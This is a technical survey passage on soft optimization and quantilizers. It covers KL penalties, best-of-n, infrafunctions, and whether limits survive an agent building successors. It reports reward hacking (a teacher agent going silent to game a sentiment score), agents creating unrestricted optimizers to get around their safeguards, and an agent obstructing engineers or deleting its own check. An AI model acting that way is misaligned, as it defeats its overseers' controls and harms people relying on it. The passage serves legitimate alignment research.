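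In November 2021 the LessWrong user itaibn0 reached a still more pessimistic conclusion by comparing a quantilizer with a perfect optimizer that can output only n bits. Suppose the base distribution consists of random programs. The best n-bit program makes up roughly 2⁻ⁿ of them, so a quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well as the optimizer. Conversely, in a fixed list of pseudorandom programs, a program from the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction should appear within roughly the first 2ⁿ entries. The optimizer can output that program's position in about n bits, plus a constant for the code that generates the list. The two designs therefore perform equally well, up to a few bits. MIRI researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and were dissatisfied with the idea, so itaibn0 judged quantilizers a failure.

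The replies focused on the base distribution. Nearly all random motor commands leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, so quantilizing over them requires an extremely small q to get coffee. If people steering the robot by joystick succeed half the time, the top 25% of their attempts should already beat the average person. In itaibn0's terms, this is a human imitator plus a superintelligence that can contribute only two bits. The equivalence therefore supports starting from a good imitator and selecting lightly rather than rejecting every quantilizer.

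### Fine-tuning as soft optimization

Drawing 1,000 samples for every answer is expensive, but training can build the same preference into the model. Gillen's 2023 post gives the link. Let L(a) be a weight for each output a, and let the model learn the distribution P that maximizes

average over P of log L(a) − KL(P‖D).

If Z is the average of L under the base distribution D, this expression equals log Z − KL(P‖D·L/Z). KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best P is D(a)·L(a)/Z, the base distribution reweighted by L. If L is 1 above some score and 0 below it, Z equals q and P is a q-quantilizer. Since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, Gillen suggested a smooth approximation to this step function. Gillen still lacked a fast way to compute L for a language model one output at a time.

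Developers commonly fine-tune language models with a close relative of this objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that this variant has the same form, with the reward serving as evidence that updates the base model. Here L is exp(reward/β), which keeps growing with the reward instead of levelling off.

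The difference matters when the proxy makes a large mistake. Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 under the base model, and β is 0.1. The best fine-tuned model makes the top outputs about ten times as likely, much like a 0.1-quantilizer. But if one output in a million wrongly gets a reward of 3, the fine-tuned model would produce it 99.98% of the time, while the quantilizer would produce it once in 100,000 outputs.

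### Does staying close to a base model prevent harm?

Carey's game experiments trained actual quantilizers. Much of the later work tests relatives, which limit the agent in different ways.

| Method | How it chooses | Most it can multiply an output's base probability by |
|---|---|---|
| q-quantilizer | At random from the top fraction q | 1/q |
| Best-of-n | The highest-scoring of n samples | n |
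| Soft best-of-n | At random from n samples, favouring high scores | n |
| KL-penalized fine-tuning | By reweighting all outputs by exp(reward/β) | No fixed limit |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, under a KL limit, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying almost identical to the base model and doing no better in true utility. This can happen when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose an error above 1,000 has a base probability of one in a billion. A policy that produces such errors 1% of the time gains at least 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If errors above a million have a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸, producing them once in 100,000 times gains as much with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats.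 A quantilizer prevents this because it has a fixed cap on how much it can multiply the base probability of any outcome.

Two of the paper's theorems cover quantilizers, since they concern an agent that picks at random among all outputs above some proxy score. They require errors to be independent of true utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than true utility, raising the threshold eventually brings average true utility back to that of the base distribution. If the errors are light enough and true utility has no upper limit, average true utility grows without limit as the threshold rises. Without independence, even light-tailed errors that average zero can prevent this growth. For example, if errors occur only for actions with true utility between −1 and 1, and are large enough there, a high threshold selects almost only those actions.

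Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, using 30,000 random token sequences and, for the larger model, 16,000 sequences from a chat model. Most results looked light-tailed. But other researchers had seen true performance fall as optimization increased, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on true utility. The encouraging theorem therefore probably doesn't describe real reward models.

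Even if the reward model were perfect on familiar text, the imitator would still be a problem. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to shorter ones. For each hypothesis, there is another that agrees with it until some event that has never happened, then predicts reward-maximizing behaviour. If this second hypothesis takes Δ extra bits of program, the imitator must give it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original, and past data cannot lower that ratio. An agent can wait for such an event, incur about Δ bits of KL divergence once, and maximize reward from then on, even if the real people would never do so. More data barely helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

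The theorem is about KL limits, but a quantilizer that selects by more than about Δ bits could exploit the same loophole. One choice at q = 1/1000 uses about 10 bits, which is probably too few to reach the loophole, but thirty separate choices at that q use about 300 bits in total.

In the accompanying experiment, an agent played a teacher in a text conversation and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The language model Mixtral served as both the student and the base model, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Empty replies counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because the base model assigns high probability to further silence once a conversation has gone silent. With 10 nats, the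 agent shifted toward the same behavior with moderate success. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's transcripts better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%.

A quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats has a q of about 1/22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the base model seems to have given silence more probability than people do. A quantilizer over whole conversations would probably exploit the same flaw at a similar divergence. An agent limited to 20 nats can be almost always silent only if the base model gives silent conversations a total probability of roughly one in 485 million or more. If those conversations scored highest, a quantilizer with a q of that size would select them.

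The paper's remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and uses the remaining probability to request help from a human. With high probability, it never gives an action a higher probability than the human demonstrator does. This would also suit a quantilizer, because capping an action's probability at 1/q times the imitator's also caps it at 1/q times the human's. But nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently.

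### Best-of-n in practice

Best-of-n is the common method closest to Jermyn's proposal. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied how its average true reward changes with n. They claim that for any bounded true reward, this average either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once, which is too broad. Suppose true reward is 1 for the bottom 90% of outputs by proxy score, 0 for the next 9.9%, 1 for the next 0.099%, and 0 for the top 0.001%. The average falls from 0.90 at n = 1 to about 0.05 at n = 50, climbs to 0.94 at n = 5,000, and then falls toward 0. The result does hold for best-of-n if true reward rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases.

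In a controlled test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong only for the top 5%. From around n = 50, soft best-of-n with tuned softness got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, which they treated as the true reward. Tuning found the peak when true reward rose and then fell, but the base model itself was the best choice when the proxy was always at odds with true reward. Tuning needs a sample of true rewards, so it has the same difficulty as Gillen's method of setting q, because people can score only the outcomes they can evaluate.

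*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on simulated robots in 60 task settings. A fixed policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time, and a simulator with deliberate errors chose among them. On average, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe task completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. But in one group of tasks involving human safety, going from 30 candidates to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised safety violations from 10% to 18%. The paper highlights this group because the effect was strong there.

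More candidates also gave the faulty simulator more chances to miss a danger. When the selection rule rejected every action that looked unsafe, it still chose 95 unsafe actions with 5 candidates and 161 with 75. Choosing more softly among the 75 raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. The increase was smaller with noisy object positions, from 44.5% to 45.8%. These are the best results from four levels of softness with 600 episodes each, so chance could account for part of the gain. No single level worked best throughout.

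## Would a soft optimizer stay soft after changing itself or building a successor?

The limits described so far restrict how an agent picks a plan, but not what happens once the plan is running. A quantilizer asked for a new medicine might pick a plan that begins with writing a second program, and that program might search for medicines with no limit.

This worry is older than quantilizers. LessWrong's *Mild Optimization* page lists Stuart Armstrong's October 2011 post "Satisficers want to become maximisers". A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan with a good enough score, and a plan to build a maximizer may well be good enough. *Mild optimization*, a page on the former online encyclopedia Arbital, which had many pages on AI alignment, points out that the plan needn't involve a complete new agent, because at many steps in a chain of reasoning, taking the highest-ranked option is just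 as easy as taking a random high-ranked one.

### Two meanings of reflective stability

LessWrong's *Reflective stability* gives the usual definition. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it would only rewrite itself or build a successor when the resulting agent would think the same way in that respect. An agent that cares only about paperclips is stable in its goal, because a successor with another goal would make fewer paperclips. A satisficer approves of building another satisficer, but it isn't stable, because it may also approve of building a maximizer.

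An agent fails this test if it would want to change how it decides. The standard example is an agent that judges actions only by what they cause. Suppose it learns that a predictor will examine it tomorrow and will put a large prize in a box only if it expects the agent to leave a small prize behind. Once the predictor has acted, the agent's choice can't change what is in the box, so the agent would take the small prize too. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. The agent does better by rewriting itself today into one that would leave the small prize.

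Jeremy Gillen uses "stable" in a narrower sense. If an agent's way of deciding includes a safeguard against Goodhart's law, such as randomizing, a stable agent almost never follows a plan that indirectly gets around the safeguard. A quantilizer can fail this test even if it has no preference for changing itself. Suppose 0.5% of the plans in the base distribution build an unrestricted optimizer, and these plans have the highest proxy scores. A 10% quantilizer picks one of them 5% of the time, and a 1% quantilizer picks one half the time. At q = 0.5% or below, it always does. The 1/q guarantee holds in every case, but it doesn't cover the optimizer that now causes the harm.

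### When each round chooses the next

The risk compounds if one quantilizer's output determines how the next one works. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, examined this case in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (December 2020). Demski wanted a system that could learn from imperfect human feedback, including feedback on how to interpret feedback. The quantilizer selects among question-answering systems. Besides answering ordinary questions, each system can specify how to score candidates for its replacement and which distribution is safe to sample them from. People supply the first scoring rule and base distribution. In every later round, one randomly drawn system supplies the scoring rule and another supplies the distribution, so no system evaluates itself.

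If a catastrophe has probability c under the first base distribution, the 1/q guarantee limits its probability to at most c/q after one round, c/q² after two, and so on. With c at one in a million and q = 0.1, the bound is one in ten after five rounds. After six rounds it reaches 1 and no longer limits the probability.

Demski's second worry was value drift. If a round happens to draw a poor scoring rule, it selects a bad system, which then supplies a scoring rule or a distribution to a later round. In the idealized scheme, each system depends on two from the round before, so a system in round 21 depends on about a million draws from the first round. Good systems might correct small errors in their inputs, but only if the process starts close enough to the right values and each round improves on the last.

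Even the first round may be too dangerous. It has to select hard, because only a few candidates will fit the human data well. But many others could have equally coherent values quite different from the ones people intended. If one candidate in a million fits the data and one in a thousand has such values, c/q is 1,000 and the guarantee is useless.

One repair Demski suggested in the comments was to sample only systems close to the current one. This requires catastrophic changes to be rare near an aligned system, which is easier to believe than that aligned systems are common in general. But "close" is hard to define. A single changed line of code might reverse a system's values, so Demski preferred to measure closeness by comparing systems' answers. However, a system could keep its own values and recommend that its successor reverse them. The measure would then have to compare the answers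 of the system's successors, and of their successors, and each extra generation makes sampling harder.

Another repair was to continue only if each round is an improvement, and perhaps only if it halves the risk of catastrophe. If the first round's risk is one in a million, the total then stays below two in a million however many rounds follow. Halving is hard to guarantee because selection with q = 0.1 can multiply the risk by ten, so each new base distribution must have at most a twentieth of the previous round's risk. The earlier systems also have to estimate that risk, and one bad estimate could itself lead to catastrophe. Demski hadn't worked out how the risks would accumulate, and suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

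### Appel's infrafunctions

In 2023 Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, described a kind of agent that, unlike the single quantilizer and the recursive one, has a reason of its own to keep the limit on its optimization.

Appel began by explaining why an ordinary agent would drop its limit. Expected utility is an average, so a random mix of actions can't score higher than its best action. If one action is worth 10 and another 8, a coin flip between them is worth 9. Randomizing is therefore optimal only among equally good actions, and an agent that can rewrite itself gains by removing any other randomness. This seems to rule out every safety method that relies on random choice.

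The result changes if the agent has a set of candidate utility functions and judges each distribution over actions, P, by its worst case:

score(P) = the minimum, over every V in the set, of the average of V under P.

Appel calls this an infrafunction. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and two candidate utility functions. The first gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, and the second does the reverse. Choosing either action outright has a worst case of 0, but a coin flip between them averages 0.5 under both candidates. Randomizing is therefore the best choice, and a more intelligent agent would reach the same conclusion.

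Quantilizing follows from one particular set. Let U be the proxy utility, and let the set contain every V for which

average over D of |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ k.

The agent believes that its proxy is wrong in ways it can't correct, but that the average error under the base distribution D is small. It believes nothing else about true utility, so a q-quantilizer's score equals its guaranteed true utility. In the uniform example, this was highest at q = 0.1. Turning into a maximizer would lower the score, so the agent has no reason to do it.

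Jessica Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy had already proved that quantilizing is optimal in this case. Appel's Lp Ball Theorem extends the result to other ways of measuring the error. For any p from 1 to infinity, let the set contain every V for which

(average over D of |U(a) − V(a)|^p)^(1/p) ≤ k.

A larger p gives more weight to large errors. The score of P is then

average of U under P − k · ‖P/D‖ᵣ, where 1/p + 1/r = 1.

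Here ‖P/D‖ᵣ measures how unevenly P changes the base probabilities. It is the r-th root of the average, over D, of (P(a)/D(a))^r. The best distribution is

P(a) = s · D(a) · max(U(a) − b, 0)^(p−1),

where b is a cut-off and s makes the probabilities add up to 1. At p = 1 every action above the cut-off is scaled up equally, which is quantilizing. At p = 2 an action's probability is scaled up in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. As p approaches infinity, the agent takes the highest-scoring action that D contains. For the uniform example with k = 0.005, this gives:

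| p | What the designers must know about the error | Most the agent multiplies a base probability by | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its average size is at most 0.005 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Its root-mean-square size is at most 0.005 | about 47 | about 0.96 |
| ∞ | It never exceeds 0.005 | No limit | 0.995 |

The lower rows allow more optimization because their assumptions are stronger. Suppose the proxy is perfect except for one action in a million, which it overrates by 100. The average error is 0.0001, well within the limit. But the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and the largest error is 100, so the other two assumptions are false.

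*Infrafunctions Proofs*, the companion to Appel's post, derives the formula for the score in full. Appel argues that moving a little probability from one chosen action to another can't improve the best distribution's score, but says this part has only a "physics level of rigor".

### Staying consistent over time

An agent that is content with its infrafunction today might still want to replace it after learning something. In the example with A and B, suppose the agent flips the coin and it lands heads, which selects A. If the agent now judges A afresh, A's worst case is 0 again, so the agent would rather flip the coin a second time.

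The update rule in Appel's Dynamic Consistency theorem avoids this. After any history of actions and observations, the agent restricts each candidate utility function to what can still happen, weights it by the probability of that history, and adds the candidate's expected utility from all the other histories. By the theorem, optimizing the updated infrafunction always does at least as well on the original infrafunction as switching to any other goal.

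In the example, the agent would have chosen B on tails, which already gives the second candidate an expected utility of 0.5 and the first candidate none. Choosing A on heads raises the first candidate to 0.5 as well, so the agent chooses A and doesn't flip again.

However, the right action depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose, a dependence Appel called undesirable. For example, if the agent would have chosen A on tails, it should choose B on heads. Two agents with the same infrafunction and the same observations can therefore be right to act differently. A real agent would have to keep track of its policy for all the branches it didn't take, or at least a good summary of that policy.

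### Gillen's objection

Gillen liked infrafunctions as a description of a soft optimizer's goals, but thought Appel had given the wrong reason for their stability. Most of the difficulty is in satisfying the assumption that the proxy's average error is at most k. If that assumption holds, a plain quantilizer is already stable in Gillen's sense.

A plan that builds a very harmful optimizer has a large hidden cost, so it must be very rare under the base distribution, or the average error would exceed k. Plans with a hidden cost of at least h can have a total base probability of at most k/h, so a q-quantilizer picks one of them with probability at most k/(hq). With k = 0.005, q = 0.1 and a hidden cost of 1,000, that probability is at most 1 in 20,000. Gillen argued that the same holds for plans with many steps if the agent samples each step from the right distribution over whole plans.

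But if 0.5% of plans build such an optimizer, as in the earlier example, k must be at least 5, not 0.005. The best guarantee is then only −4.5, from pure imitation. An agent that wrongly believed k was 0.005 would keep its infrafunction, as Appel's theorem implies, and a 10% quantilizer would still build the optimizer 5% of the time. Appel's theorem is about the first meaning of stability and Gillen's objection is about the second, so both can be right. Gillen's objection matters more for safety, because an agent that keeps a mistaken goal can still build a maximizer.

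Gillen expects a small k to be hard to get. A simple distribution over plans doesn't clearly separate those that create optimizers from those that don't, and creating an optimizer is the default way to accomplish something difficult. Some region near the top of the ranking will always consist mostly of plans that create optimizers.

### A narrow or a broad base distribution

Another commenter had assumed that any quantilizer would be stable, since it behaves as if it believed the error bound, even if the bound is false. They then noticed that if every action in the base distribution turns the agent into something other than a quantilizer, any action it picks will do so.

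The commenter had pictured a narrow base distribution, such as the actions people take through a particular user interface. People aren't quantilizers, so this distribution doesn't include "stop being a quantilizer", but it could include "create a successor" because people do build software agents. The commenter saw no reason why a quantilizer would favour building another quantilizer if people built quantilizers and plain optimizers equally often.

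Gillen doubted that anyone could know such a distribution was safe. Estimating its average true utility by experiment would mean running the agent many times, including some runs with its most dangerous behaviour. Gillen also thought that allowing only known behaviours would restrict the agent's capabilities too much, and preferred a broad distribution with the dangerous regions ruled out. The commenter agreed that in practice designers would have only a trained approximation of human behaviour. A narrow distribution makes the bound more believable but leaves less for the agent to find, while with a broad one, safety depends on whatever rules out the dangerous plans.

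### A power penalty and conservative boundaries

Gillen has proposed two ways of ruling out plans that build an unrestricted optimizer. In the January 2023 post on soft optimization, Gillen's best guess was to penalize plans that gain much more power than the quantilizer should have. The penalty would use Alex Turner's attainable utility, which measures how well an agent could pursue various goals. A plan that builds an unrestricted optimizer would usually score high on this measure, and the penalty would then push it out of the top slice.

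The penalty has to catch nearly all of these plans. If it misses a fifth of them, the missed plans make up 0.1% of the base distribution and still score highest, so a 1% quantilizer picks one of them 10% of the time. Harder selection favours the plans that the penalty misses, just as it favours errors in the proxy.

In the exchange with Appel, Gillen suggested drawing simple, conservative boundaries around familiar behaviour and states of the world. Crossing a boundary would lower the worst-case utility, because the agent would have to allow for much larger errors beyond it. A simple boundary needs few examples to learn and is harder for a strong optimizer to exploit. An infrafunction can represent many such boundaries at once, while a quantilizer would have to build them all into its base distribution.

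Infrafunctions might also help with what Gillen considers the other main difficulty, computing only as much as the next few actions require. If its boundaries cover a successor's actions or the unfamiliar states that would result, the agent could wait until it considers building a particular successor to work out that the successor would be dangerous. This advantage disappears if the infrafunction covers only complete policies, because whoever proved the error bound must already have worked out the consequences of most policies.

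The drawback, which Gillen thought unavoidable, is that an agent that avoids unfamiliar states has an incentive to stop people from causing them. Suppose engineers plan to build a new kind of power station, and the resulting state would lie outside the boundary. The agent's worst-case score would fall even if it had no part in the project, so it gains by obstructing the engineers. An infrafunction over the agent's own policies doesn't create this incentive, but it also doesn't account for a successor's effects on the world. The designers would need to make the agent responsible for its successors' actions but not for anyone else's, and Gillen didn't have a way to specify that.

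### Does the limit have to last?

Gillen's later proposal, *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, builds its check for loopholes into the agent's goal, so a successor with the same goal would run the same check. In the comments, Gillen cited reflective stability as an advantage over an agent that asks for clarification, which might rewrite itself. But a commenter described how a similar scheme could fail by accident. The agent plans by simulating a version of itself without the check. If the plan includes an edit at a particular place in its code, the same keystrokes in the real agent's code might delete part of the check.

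TsviBT, in *TsviBT's Shortform*, gives a general reason for making the safeguard part of the goal. A highly capable mind keeps acquiring knowledge, which changes it deeply, and strong goals act on every part of it, including its constraints. In *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, TsviBT concludes that whatever keeps shaping the mind's goals must actively preserve itself, though there may be exceptions. A q that the designers set from outside doesn't do this, but Appel's agent protects its randomness because its goal makes randomizing worthwhile.

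Other researchers have asked how necessary it is for alignment to survive an agent's reflection on its own values, a property called reflective stability. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) traces many of the theoretical obstacles to alignment to this property. In an earlier post of the same name, Lucassen noted that most alignment work doesn't aim for reflective stability, and thought this was probably the most sensible approach. It could still fail, because long tasks may require the ability to reconsider a plan, and an agent that does so might reconsider its limits too.

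Gillen's 2023 plan needed the limit to last only long enough for the first powerful soft optimizers to help people find a more permanent solution, before the systems could drift too far. A commenter who was summarizing Demski's post for the Alignment Newsletter also doubted that a safety method had to work at every level of capability. Designers could instead ensure that each system preserves some simple property in its successors. For example, a system might return to a safe default in any situation not on an approved list, which people could lengthen over time. If the list proved too short, the system would fail at its task and people would notice.

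Demski replied that a system only slightly more capable than any human, with slightly wrong values, could still do lasting damage, for example by steering alignment research in the wrong direction. The designers would also have to know how capable the system was, and it might be more capable than its performance suggested. The commenter thought safety methods could keep working with many orders of magnitude more computing power and data, which would leave room for such mistakes.
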